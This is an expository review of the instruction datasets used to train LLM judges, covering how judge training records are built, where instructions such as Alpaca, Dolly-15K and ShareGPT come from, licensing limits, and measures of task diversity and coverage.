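# Instruction Datasets for Training AI Judges and the Case for New Seed Tasks

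## What is a trained judge, and what is it trained on?

A judge is a large language model that grades the output of other models. It reads a request and one or more answers, then returns a score or picks the better answer. Developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks, filter training data, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning. They make a trained judge by fine-tuning an existing model, usually a small open one, on thousands of examples of judging.

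Automatic grading used to consist mostly of counting the words an answer shares with a reference text. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives an example of how this fails. The question is how many albums the Rosslyn Mountain Boys, a band that released two, would have made with two more. The answer "4" is correct but shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0.00 on ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap. A sentence that breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" scores 0.30. The trained judge gives the first answer 10 points and the second 1.

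*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang et al., 2024) defines judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes n candidate answers and returns a result R. When n = 1, the judging is pointwise and R is typically a score, such as 4 out of 5. When n = 2, it is pairwise and R is usually the better answer. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu et al., 2026) cites studies in which pairwise verdicts were often less noisy than scores and closer to human preferences. But a pairwise verdict reduces every consideration to one choice. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore uses pointwise judging with a list of criteria c₁, …, cₘ and weights w₁, …, wₘ. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the weights combine those decisions into a single score. Comparing two answers' scores still gives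 a winner, and readers can check which criterion decided the comparison.

### Why train a judge when a stronger model will do it on request?

None of this requires training. Anyone with access to a strong general model can describe the task in a prompt and ask for a verdict.

One reason to train a small judge anyway is cost. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports that choosing the best of sixteen answers costs about 8 cents per prompt with GPT-5.6 and 13 cents with Claude Opus 5.5, both with reasoning switched on. That is cheap for one prompt, but reinforcement learning can require judging many long answers at every step, each against several criteria. Xie and colleagues reduced the cost by training a small classifier that reads the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Used as the source of reward, this judge raised another model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643.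 An ordinary text-writing judge with 8 billion parameters raised it only to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to judge.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) adds two reasons but does not measure either. A provider can change the model behind a paid service without notice, so scores from March and June may come from different judges. Every text the user submits also leaves the user's network, which rules out the service for some confidential material.

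Accuracy is a weaker reason to train a judge than the literature sometimes suggests. Singh and colleagues describe fine-tuned judges as often preferred over prompted frontier models, with better performance at smaller sizes, but direct comparisons are less favorable. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained judges of 8 and 20 billion parameters on 2.5 million examples and compared them with GPT-5. On JudgeBench, a set of hard answer pairs in which one answer is verifiably correct, the trained judges scored 55.7% and 64.3%, and GPT-5 scored 84.9%. A verdict counted as right only if it was correct with the answers in either order. On When2Call, which concerns the use of software tools, the trained judges did better than GPT-5, scoring 80.3% and 76.7% against 75.8%.

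General models have improved since. In Subramanian's tests of November 2026, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.1% and 94.7% on JudgeBench when they reasoned first (scored more leniently, as an average over the two orders). Fourteen specialised "decision models", which return probabilities without writing any text, scored between 66.6% and 84.6%. Most of these are commercial services rather than open judges, so the comparison is loose. One useful comparison controls for size. A general model of 4 billion parameters scored 84.0% when it had time to reason, and a decision model of the same size scored 66.6%, but the general model took a median of 117 seconds per judgment and the decision model took 0.7.

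Among open models, *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that specialised judges did not consistently beat general models, although its own 14-billion-parameter judge did. In a narrow field, open judges can come much closer to closed models. In *OSReward* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter judge trained on records of computer use matched the average closed model. Sometimes a small model needs no judge training. When Laddha and colleagues gave an off-the-shelf 14-billion-parameter model the reference answer and asked whether a solution was right or wrong, it agreed with the answer key 89.55% of the time.

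Training most clearly helps a small model give its verdicts in a usable form. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) prompted untrained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to judge, and could extract a usable verdict only about three times in four. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no verdicts, and its accuracy on one rubric test rose from 0.518 to 0.902. The same training lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.888 to 0.846. A trained judge is therefore best thought of as a cheap tool that its owner controls, and probably not the most accurate judge available. Its performance depends heavily on its training data, because it is good at the kinds of judging that data contained.

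### Inside a training record

Singh and colleagues write a pairwise judgment as

(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

where Q is the question or instruction, R₁ and R₂ are the two answers, C is an explanation and V is the verdict. C is optional, since a judge can learn to give the verdict alone. The formula has no separate symbol for the criterion. Xu and colleagues give it one: their input begins with a "protocol" p, which states the kind of judging and the rubric, meaning the criterion together with a description of what earns each score. Here is an invented record with all the parts in place.

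| Part | Content | What the judge can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction (Q) | Explain to a six-year-old why the moon changes shape. | What people ask for, and for whom |
| Answer 1 (R₁) | The phases result from the changing angle between sun, earth and moon, which alters the illuminated fraction we see. | What a correct but unsuitable answer looks like |
| Answer 2 (R₂) | The moon is a ball, and the sun lights up one side. As the moon goes round us, we see more or less of the bright side. | What a suitable one looks like |
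| Criterion (in p) | Could a young child follow this without help? | Which difference between the answers counts |
| Reference answer (optional) | The sun shines on half the moon. Some nights we see the whole bright half, and some nights only a slice. | What a good answer contains, in case the judge does not know |
| Explanation (C) | Both are correct. Answer 1 depends on "phases", "angle" and "illuminated fraction"; answer 2 uses words a child knows. | How to get from the criterion to the verdict |
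| Verdict (V) | Answer 2 | Which answer should win |

The verdict here depends on the criterion. If the instruction were rewritten for a first-year astronomy student and the criterion changed to precision, the verdict would flip even though both answers stayed the same. A judge trained only on records about overall quality gets no practice at changing its verdict to fit the criterion. For pointwise judging, the record would hold one answer, and the criterion would expand into a rubric: 5 if a six-year-old could retell the explanation, 3 if an adult would have to explain a word or two, and 1 if the child would be lost.

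Judges can also pick up unwanted habits from the layout of the records. Zhu and colleagues found that judges trained without reference answers did poorly when they received one, and that judges trained with reference answers did poorly without one. They therefore mixed both kinds of record. They also duplicated records with the two answers swapped, so that a judge could not succeed by favouring whichever came first. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found a similar rigidity in Prometheus 2, a trained judge meant to accept custom criteria. It produced unexpected results with any prompt they wrote themselves, so they had to use the one its developers supply.

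The order of a judge's outputs also matters. Zhu and colleagues' JudgeLM writes its scores before its reasons, so a user who wants only the scores can save time by stopping there. But a language model produces text from left to right, so reasons written after a score cannot have influenced it. Many newer judges write their reasons first.

### How developers build the data

Building a judge dataset involves collecting instructions, generating answers to them, and obtaining judgments of the answers. According to *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), the instructions usually come from existing instruction datasets, the answers from a range of models, and the judgments from GPT-4 or human annotators. Zhu and colleagues followed this pattern for JudgeLM. They sampled 105,000 instructions from existing public collections, gathered answers from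 eleven open models, and drew a random pair of answers for each instruction. GPT-4, the teacher model whose judgments JudgeLM was to imitate, scored each pair and gave reasons, once with a reference answer and once without. Zhu and colleagues used 100,000 instructions for training and 5,000 for testing, and corrected the test judgments by hand.

The first step, collecting instructions, limits the other two. If no instruction calls for an answer to a child, the answering models will never produce an answer that fails a child who asked, however many models there are, and even the best teacher model will never have that failure to explain. A developer can partly get around this limit by attaching new criteria to old instructions, such as whether an answer about mortgage rates would suit a six-year-old. But nearly every answer would fail, because the instruction didn't ask for an answer suited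 to a six-year-old, and a judge learns little from comparing two answers that both fail.

Xu and colleagues ran into this limit even after assembling 1.4 million existing examples. The pairwise data was mostly about chat, with little on reasoning and few examples of judging whether a single answer was correct. So they added data from other sources. For tool use, they took correct function calls and inserted errors, such as an argument of the wrong type. Their 20-billion-parameter judge scored 15 points higher than the general model it started from on the tool-use test, but only 5 points higher on JudgeBench. That fits the idea that training on new kinds of task teaches new skills, but they changed much else in the same training run, so the gain can't all be attributed to the tool-use data.

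### From records to a judge

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce judgments whose verdict is known to be right. In preference optimisation, usually direct preference optimisation (DPO), it is given a right and a wrong judgment of the same answers and learns to make the right one more probable. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own judgments and receives a reward when the verdict matches the known correct verdict.

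The methods require different parts of a record. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs (x, y⁺), where x is the input (Q, R₁, R₂) and y⁺ is a correct judgment, usually from a teacher model. DPO uses triplets (x, y⁺, y⁻), which add an incorrect judgment. Reinforcement learning needs only x and the true verdict, with no teacher's explanation. However, *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the reward depends on the verdict alone, a careful explanation and a muddled one receive the same reward whenever both reach the right answer. The paper proposes training separate specialist judges for mathematics, code and safety, and having them correct a single student judge word by word. Developers also combine methods. Qian and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on about 8,500 model-written panel discussions that had reached the same verdict as a human, then used reinforcement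 learning.

All these recipes start from x, which is built from an instruction. A better training method can extract more from the instructions in a dataset, but it does not add new ones.

### Two meanings of "seed task"

Zhu and colleagues use "seed tasks" for their 105,000 instructions, which they sampled from existing datasets and which were not written with judging in mind. Each instruction goes into the training record unchanged, along with a pair of answers to it and a judgment of those answers. Xu and colleagues use "seed" in much the same way when they call existing sets of questions "seed datasets".

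Self-instruct, a procedure for generating instruction data, starts with a small set of hand-written seed tasks. A model reads a few of them as examples and writes new tasks. JudgeLM uses "seed tasks" differently, for 105,000 instructions drawn from existing collections. A proposal to "add seed tasks" to a judge dataset could therefore mean drawing more instructions from existing collections or having people write tasks that those collections may lack. The second meaning is the useful one for discussing gaps in the data, and JudgeLM's 105,000 seed tasks are better called instructions.

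Zhu and colleagues built their own dataset because, they wrote, existing ones "present limitations in terms of diversity and the granularity of judgment criteria". The only example they named was the training data for PandaLM, another early judge, whose instructions came from a single collection of 52,000. Diversity and granularity need separate evidence, since a dataset can cover many tasks but judge them all on vague overall quality, or apply a detailed rubric only to chat. Zhu and colleagues gave no count of task types or criteria to support either claim. They did report that their training set was twice the size of PandaLM's, but a larger dataset doesn't necessarily have more varied tasks or more detailed criteria, and their own instructions also came from existing collections.

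## Which public instruction datasets do judges learn from?

JudgeLM took its 105,000 instructions from Alpaca-GPT4, Dolly-15K, GPT4All-LAION and ShareGPT. In 2023 researchers were using all four collections to train small open models to answer like ChatGPT, and at least three date from a few weeks in March and April of that year. Later judge datasets draw on a wider range of sources, though several use these collections or data derived from them.

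### Where the instructions come from

The oldest part of this family is a list of 175 tasks. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote them for *Self-Instruct* with their labmates at the University of Washington. They aimed for varied and interesting uses of a language model and did not look at existing datasets. Twenty-five of the tasks ask for a label from a short list, such as whether an email is a promotion. The other 150 are open-ended, such as converting 85°F to Celsius, naming exercises for reducing belly fat at home, or writing an email turning down a job offer.

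*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used those 175 tasks to generate 52,000 instructions, each with an answer, for less than $500. The Stanford team showed the tasks as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it write more. They released the dataset in March 2023.

In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, Peng, Li and colleagues created Alpaca-GPT4 by keeping all 52,000 Alpaca instructions and having GPT-4 write new answers. When people compared the helpfulness of an assistant trained on GPT-4's answers with one trained on the older answers, they preferred the former 54% of the time and the latter 20% of the time. The new answers make much less difference to a judge dataset, which normally collects fresh answers from other models. A judge developer who picks Alpaca-GPT4 over Alpaca gets better reference answers but no new tasks.

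Databricks, a data company, had its employees write Dolly-15K, a set of about 15,000 instructions with answers, and released it in April 2023. The instructions cover brainstorming, classification, summarization, information extraction, free writing, and questions with and without a supplied text. Thousands of employees took part, according to VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use*.

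Zhu and colleagues use the name GPT4All-LAION, which presumably refers to the part of the GPT4All data that came from LAION, a nonprofit that releases open training data. *GPT4All* (2023) describes sending public prompts to GPT-3.5-Turbo in one week of March 2023 and collecting about a million answers. The prompts came from Stack Overflow, a collection of older language-processing tasks called P3, and part of a dataset published by LAION. Cleaning left 437,605 prompt-answer pairs across all three sources.

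ShareGPT consists of conversations that users chose to share from ChatGPT, so its tasks are typically whatever people were asking ChatGPT at the time, often over several turns. Its size varies between versions. Peng and colleagues report 70,000 conversations in the version used to train Vicuna, an early open chatbot, while *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) lists 52,000. The name "ShareGPT" alone therefore doesn't identify exactly which data a paper used.

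Two later sets of logs are much bigger. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS, the group that started it, published a million conversations from its sites in 2023. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released WildChat, another million conversations, which it collected by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their chats recorded. These logs come closest to real use, but they need cleaning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) took some of the questions for its judge test from WildChat. Because user logs can contain private or inappropriate material, the researchers filtered the questions automatically and then read every one they had selected.

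The last kind of dataset collects older language-processing tasks. The best known is Super-NaturalInstructions (2022), which gathers more than 1,600 tasks from earlier research and gives each one written instructions. A typical task is to decide whether a review is positive. Wang, Kordi and colleagues point out that researchers proposed most of these tasks for research, and that the tasks lean heavily toward classification. P3 is similar, and the GPT4All team deleted all the P3 data from its dataset because so many of the prompts produced one-word answers.

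### PandaLM and the 175 tasks

PandaLM is the clearest case of a judge whose training instructions all come from one source. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) sampled them from Alpaca, so they all derive from the 175 seed tasks. Five open models of about 7 billion parameters answered the instructions. For each pair of answers, GPT-3.5 picked the better one or called a tie, gave a reason, and wrote a reference answer. The team discarded any comparison where the verdict changed when the answers were swapped, which left 300,000.

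The PandaLM team fine-tuned all five models on Alpaca's data before asking them to answer Alpaca's instructions, so the models had already seen the questions in training, along with text-davinci-003's answers. That probably made their answers better and more alike than they would have been on unfamiliar questions, in which case PandaLM learned from an unusual sample of mistakes.

The test instructions also come from the self-instruct paper. Wang, Kordi and colleagues had written another 252 tasks to evaluate their own models, based on everyday applications such as email, social media and programming. The PandaLM paper describes sampling from this set. Five models make ten possible pairs, so 252 tasks would give 2,520 comparisons, close to the roughly 2,500 that Wang, Yu and colleagues report starting with.

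One research group wrote both the tasks behind PandaLM's training data and the tasks in its main test. Wang, Kordi and colleagues found only one instruction in both sets, "answer the following question", and the questions that followed it were different. They also matched each seed task with the most similar instruction in each of two test sets and measured the overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.34 for the 252 tasks and 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions. The resemblance is modest, but it makes good results on PandaLM's test weaker evidence of general ability than good results on tasks written by other people.

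The PandaLM team wanted to find the best training settings for models fine-tuned on Alpaca's data, and used PandaLM to compare 80 combinations of settings for each of the five models. Alpaca's instructions were a sensible choice for that purpose, but their narrowness becomes a problem when someone uses PandaLM, or its data, for general judging.

### How much did JudgeLM widen the pool?

Zhu and colleagues criticised the diversity of PandaLM's data, but one of their four sources, Alpaca-GPT4, contains the same instructions that PandaLM used. They filtered the combined pool and then sampled from it at random, but do not give a breakdown by source. Alpaca-GPT4 has 52,000 instructions, so the overlap can be at most about half of the 105,000. It may well be lower, depending on how large the LAION part was.

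The other datasets are a real improvement. Neither Dolly-15K nor ShareGPT derives from the 175 seed tasks. Dolly-15K added tasks written by people at work, and ShareGPT added questions from actual users.

Zhu and colleagues say JudgeLM's training set is twice the size of PandaLM's, evidently counting instructions (100,000 against 52,000). PandaLM's set is larger by number of judged comparisons, at 300,000. Counting instructions is the right way to measure coverage, because more comparisons on the same instruction show a judge more good and bad answers but no new tasks.

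### The other judge datasets

UltraFeedback (2023), which Cui and colleagues built mainly to train assistants and reward models, is the other large set from this period. Zhu and colleagues' comparison lists it as having 64,000 instructions, with scores and written comments from GPT-4. The instructions come from six public collections, including ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct. The WizardLM team made Evol-Instruct by having a model rewrite Alpaca's instructions into harder ones, so a minority of UltraFeedback also descends from the 175 tasks.

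Other developers avoided Alpaca. Auto-J (2023) started mostly from existing human preference datasets, including Chatbot Arena, and sorted its queries into 58 scenarios. Shepherd (2023), Meta's model for critiquing answers, learned from Stack Exchange and Reddit discussions and from critiques that annotators wrote for older research tasks. GPT-4 wrote new instructions, along with the rubrics, for the Feedback Collection (2023), the training data of the first Prometheus judge.

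More recent judges are surprisingly hard to trace in this way. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the training recipes of fourteen open judges. The table lists the base model, the source of the judgments, the amount of data and the training method, but not the source of the instructions. This omission is reasonable in a paper about training methods, but it is also typical of how the field describes its data.

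The same team trained its own judge with a method called CPA, using a separate add-on to one 8-billion-parameter model for each of six criteria, such as correctness and whether a text reads as AI-written. Each criterion has its own public source. Correctness uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers from models, and the AI-written criterion uses HC3, a 2023 set of questions that researchers have also used to train assistants. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) trains judges called M-Judger that can also assess answers about images. It takes about 142,000 pairs from ten public datasets, most of which developers had built to train answering models by preference optimisation.

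| Judge or dataset | Source of instructions | Size | Who judged | Kind of judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM (2023) | Alpaca | 300,000 comparisons on up to 52,000 instructions | GPT-3.5 | Pairwise |
| JudgeLM (2023) | Alpaca-GPT4, Dolly-15K, GPT4All-LAION, ShareGPT | 105,000 instructions | GPT-4; authors corrected the test part | Pairwise, with a score for each answer |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Six public collections, including ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct | 64,000 instructions | GPT-4 | Pointwise scores and comments |
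| Auto-J (2023) | Mostly existing human-preference data | A few thousand examples | GPT-4 | Pointwise and pairwise |
| Shepherd (2023) | Stack Exchange, Reddit, older research tasks | A small annotated set plus forum data | Forum users and annotators | Written critiques |
| Feedback Collection (2023) | GPT-4 | 100,000 examples | GPT-4 | Pointwise, with rubrics |
| Xu and colleagues (2025) | Existing datasets plus new data | 2.5 million examples | Mixed | Pointwise and pairwise |
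| M-Judger (2026), public part | Ten public datasets | About 142,000 pairs | Labels from the source datasets | Pairwise |
| CPA (2026) | Six public datasets, one for each criterion | About 13,000 examples | Mostly labels from the source datasets; five models voted on one criterion | Trained on both kinds, used pointwise |

All of PandaLM descends from the 175 seed tasks, as do up to half of JudgeLM and a smaller part of UltraFeedback. Auto-J, Shepherd and the Feedback Collection do not descend directly from them. Even tasks that descend from the originals can differ from them. Wang, Kordi and colleagues found that many of the instructions their model generated had little wording in common with any of the 175 originals. Whether a dataset's tasks are narrow therefore has to be measured.

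Many of the early datasets depend on OpenAI's models. Text-davinci-003 generated Alpaca's instructions, ShareGPT contains users' conversations with ChatGPT, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 supplied the judgments for PandaLM, JudgeLM, UltraFeedback, Auto-J and the Feedback Collection. Two judges trained on unrelated instructions could still have learned the same teacher model's preferences.

Researchers also still use the old prompts to study judges. *OSCAR* (2026) examines how the order of answers affects rankings. About 45% of the roughly 65,000 judgments it analyses concern prompts from UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or MT-Bench, an 80-question test from 2023.

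New judge datasets do not necessarily contain new tasks, either. *FairJudge* (2026) introduces a training set of 16,000 examples designed to vary in the order, length and formatting of the answers, the style of reasoning, and the teacher model. This variation should make a judge less sensitive to irrelevant features.

### Why did developers choose these datasets?

Price only partly explains the reuse of public instructions. Zhu and colleagues spent about $4,000 on GPT-4's judgments. At Alpaca's rate, generating 105,000 new instructions with answers would have added around $1,000, a noticeable but not prohibitive amount. Having people write the tasks would have taken far more effort, since Databricks needed thousands of employees to produce 15,000.

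A better explanation is that the existing collections came with answers. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 those answers as references to check against, and also put them in the pool of candidates to judge. A developer who starts with bare questions has to obtain reference answers separately and verify them. The public collections were also familiar, which made the result easier for others to understand and reuse.

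### Why are they a poor fit for judging?

These datasets were built to teach models to answer instructions. Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, described the aim of Dolly in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023): "We're trying to show the model how to behave." An instruction is useful for that purpose if it comes with one good answer. A judge needs instructions that competent models will answer with differing quality, and where someone can say which answer is better and why.

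Many instructions fail this test because they're too easy. Once every model can convert 85°F to Celsius, two answers to that request will differ only in wording, and a judge trained to choose between them learns to choose based on wording. This problem gets worse as models improve. A question that distinguished between 7-billion-parameter models in 2023 may not distinguish between any models that people would want to compare now.

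Other tasks are too vague. One of the 175 seed tasks that Wang, Kordi and colleagues wrote asks for an occasion when the model needed its sense of humor. That's fine as practice in answering, but the request gives no basis for preferring one anecdote to another, or for deciding whether a language model should invent one at all. If a teacher model prefers one answer over another, the judge learns the teacher's taste.

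PandaLM's test set gives some idea of how often people struggle to pick a winner. Three trained annotators judged each of about 2,500 comparisons, and the team discarded the roughly 60% on which they diverged significantly. Of the 999 that remained, 105 were ties. Wang, Yu and colleagues attribute the disagreements to questions that required extra knowledge or hard-to-find information, so vagueness isn't the only cause. Wang, Kordi and colleagues had run into a similar problem with the 252 tasks. They considered many of them, such as writing a program or turning formal logic into plain language, too hard for ordinary crowdworkers to judge, and did the rating themselves. Even then, the two raters reached only moderate agreement on a four-level scale. People wrote these tasks with some care, and Alpaca's machine-written instructions are probably no easier to judge, though they may be simpler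 to answer.

Some machine-written instructions also make no sense. Wang, Kordi and colleagues checked 200 instructions generated by their own model and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 79% came with a suitable input and 58% had a correct answer. Alpaca used a stronger model, so its rates are probably better. Wrong answers do limited harm when the data is used to train a judge rather than an assistant, because judge developers collect new answers. Bad inputs do more harm. If the instruction is to summarize an article and the article is missing, every model will fail or make something up, and the teacher will have to choose between the failures.

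Cleaning can also remove useful material. The GPT4All team deleted prompts that GPT-3.5-Turbo had refused to answer. Refusals don't show an assistant how to help, but people do ask judges whether a model was right to refuse. Zhu and colleagues filtered out examples whose reference answers were obviously wrong, irrelevant or harmful. This gave them cleaner references, but if a reference was bad because the question was difficult, they lost that question too.

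Developers can partly repair these datasets by adding better answers. In the CPA experiments, Zangooei and colleagues had a model write a second answer for each training example, one that should receive the opposite verdict. They kept the pair only if another model agreed regardless of the order in which it saw the answers. With these pairs added, the average macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives the two verdicts equal weight) across the six criteria rose from 87.9 to 90.4. Some of the gain might come from having roughly twice as much training data. The method works best when the criterion is clear enough for a model to write an answer that fails it on purpose, so it would have trouble with the request for a funny anecdote.

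### What do the licences allow?

Much of this data carries restrictions on commercial use. Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research for three reasons: Meta's LLaMA, the model they had fine-tuned, had a non-commercial licence; OpenAI's terms of use prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models; and they hadn't built adequate safety measures. The second reason matters most to someone who only wants the instructions. Zhu and colleagues applied OpenAI's terms to judges too, restricting the JudgeLM dataset to academic research and noting that Alpaca and PandaLM follow the same rule.

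Dolly-15K was partly a response to this problem. Because employees wrote the data, Databricks could license the resulting model for commercial use. But a judge trained on Dolly's instructions may still be restricted if GPT-4 grades the answers, because GPT-4's verdicts and explanations then become training data. Similarly, a developer could keep the questions that users wrote in ShareGPT and delete ChatGPT's replies, but this achieves little if another OpenAI model does the judging. Alpaca's instructions were themselves generated by an OpenAI model, so deleting the replies would still leave OpenAI output in the data.

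It is unclear whether a model that only grades answers "competes" with OpenAI, and these accounts describe the terms as of 2023. A company that wants to sell a judge would need to check the current terms for every model that contributed instructions, answers or verdicts. Using human judgments avoids the issue for the verdicts. Using a teacher model with openly available weights also avoids it, if the licence permits this kind of training. Zangooei and colleagues, for example, used two DeepSeek models to write and check their additional answers.

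## Which kinds of task do these datasets leave out, and how can one tell?

Papers on judge data often call a dataset diverse without saying what they counted. Zhu and colleagues describe JudgeLM's dataset as the most diverse of its kind, and Wang, Yu and colleagues call PandaLM's test set diverse. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) splits diversity into three parts, following earlier work in ecology and economics. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the data spreads over them, and disparity is how much the categories differ from one another. A collection of 19 kinds of poem has a lot of variety and may be perfectly balanced, but it has little disparity.

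Unlike these properties, coverage shows which tasks are missing. It is the share of tasks encountered in use that the training data also contains. Papers report it less often, probably because measuring it requires a second dataset for comparison.

### Counting categories

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of categories. It treats a category with one question the same as a category with a thousand. Shannon entropy corrects for this. If pᵢ is the share of instructions in category i, then

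H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Most people find an entropy of 2.8 hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it into exp(H), the effective number of categories. With k equally large categories, exp(H) is k. If one of ten categories holds 91% of the data and the others hold 1% each, exp(H) is only 1.6.

Both numbers depend on how one defines the categories. They also ignore how similar the categories are, so poems and song lyrics count as two categories, just as poems and tax advice do. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out this limitation for this whole family of measures.

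Labelling 50,000 instructions by hand is slow, so researchers sometimes count verbs and their objects instead ("write essay", "give example"). Wang, Kordi and colleagues did this for the 52,445 instructions that GPT-3 generated from their 175 seed tasks. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14% of the instructions, which suggests variety. But the parser found a verb with an object in only 26,559 of them. Most of the rest were questions or had a more complicated structure, such as "Classify whether this tweet contains political content or not." Because the method skips about half the data, including many of the questions, it is a poor guide to what people ask a chatbot. It also counts a letter of condolence and a letter of complaint as the same task, "write letter".

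### Measuring distance

Embeddings don't need labels. An embedding model turns each instruction into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The most common measure is the average distance between all pairs of instructions.

This average soon levels off as a dataset gains more kinds of task. If a dataset has m equally common kinds, and any two kinds are completely different, the average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/m. Doubling the number of kinds from ten to twenty raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95.

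The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, doesn't have this problem. It starts from a table K that gives the similarity of every pair of instructions, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For n instructions, let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n, which show how the variation divides among independent directions. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score uses the same formula as exp(H), with eigenvalues in place of category shares. The score is n if all n instructions are unrelated and 1 if they are all identical. Two instructions with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as about 1.75 instructions. If the similarity is 1 within each category and 0 between categories, the score equals exp(H).

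The result is only as good as the measure of similarity. Most embeddings probably respond more to topic than to type of task, so "summarize this article about volcanoes" may land closer to "why do volcanoes erupt?" than to a request to summarize a contract. The type of task matters a great deal for a judge, because checking a summary against its source differs from checking a fact. Friedman and Dieng let users supply their own similarity function, so a developer could base one on task type, but that again requires labels.

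The choice of embedding model matters too. *SELECTLLM* (Parkar, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing a small, varied subset of Dolly-15K for training an assistant. One method clustered the instructions by embedding and picked examples that were far apart. The resulting assistants scored 0.188 on average for word overlap with the reference answers when the method used one embedding model, and 0.256 when it used another. Random selection scored 0.260. So a subset can be well spread in a model's embeddings and still be worse for training than a random one.

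Two studies tested the measures themselves. Su, Wegmann and colleagues collected 21 embedding-based measures and built sets of 10,000 items in which only one of variety, balance or disparity changed. Several alternatives beat the average distance on all three. Graph entropy, which links the items into a network and measures its structure, performed best overall. Disparity was the hardest property to detect. Their test on real text used Wikipedia topics as categories, so it shows which measures detect a new topic but not whether they would also detect a new type of task.

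In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested which measures of dataset diversity predict a better assistant. They drew 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each from ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct and a third chat collection, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset, and compared 11 diversity scores with the models' results on two chat benchmarks. Vocabulary-based measures were nearly useless for prediction because good and bad datasets used similarly varied words. The sum of all distances between examples did not penalise duplicates because distant examples dominated the total.

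Their own measure, NovelSum, gives more weight to each example's nearest neighbours. It also treats distances as larger in crowded regions such as mathematics and code, where two problems can look alike and still teach different things. NovelSum had a 0.97 correlation with performance, meaning the quality of a chat assistant as graded by GPT-4. They designed it after studying how the other measures failed on these datasets, although it also did best with a second base model. It is still unclear whether NovelSum would predict the quality of a judge.

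### Coverage needs a target

If q_c is the share of the target set that falls in category c, and S is the set of categories found in the training data, then

coverage = Σ q_c, summed over the categories c in S

Facility location is a version for embeddings. It adds up the distance from each task in the target set to the nearest training task. A small total means good coverage.

Yang and colleagues included facility location among their 11 measures, but they measured coverage of the pool from which they had drawn the data. This is a sensible way to check whether a sample represents its source, but it can't reveal what the source lacks. A judge training set sampled from four chat collections could score almost perfectly on this measure and still contain no agent transcripts, because the collections had none.

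Comparing a dataset with a different test can also reverse the result. Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, sorted the prompts of two popular tests by subject. AlpacaEval was mostly general chat, with few prompts on coding, medicine, finance, law or mathematics. Arena-Hard had a much larger share of coding and mathematics, and only 30% of it was general chat. A training set made of everyday chat would therefore cover AlpacaEval well and Arena-Hard badly. The categories are somewhat rough. When Raju and colleagues built their own test, they labelled a prompt "general" if their classifier had low confidence about its subject. If they sorted AlpacaEval the same way, some of its general chat may be specialist material.

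Another option is to decide what a target should contain before collecting anything. In *The BIGGEN BENCH*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests concentrate on following instructions and neglect other abilities. They chose nine abilities, including planning, safety, tool use and working in several languages, and divided them into 77 tasks. People wrote half of the 765 examples, and GPT-4 wrote most of the rest. Choosing the tasks in advance keeps the habits of chatbot users from shaping the test, but the proportions then reflect the designers' priorities and are a poor guide to how often each task comes up. For a judge that will grade customer-service replies, a sample of the company's own requests is a better target than either kind of public test.

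### An even spread with half the target missing

Zhu and colleagues sorted the 5,000 questions in JudgeLM's validation set into 19 categories, and they report that the training questions fall into the same ones. The largest category is writing, with 625 questions (12.5%), and the smallest is technique, with 42 (0.8%).

The writing category contributes −0.125 × ln 0.125 = 0.26 to the entropy, and technique contributes 0.04. The sum over all 19 categories is H = 2.78, which gives an effective number of categories of about 16.2 out of a possible 19, an even spread. This number also depends on the labels. Dividing writing into five equal parts, such as letters and stories, would raise it to 19.8 without adding any questions.

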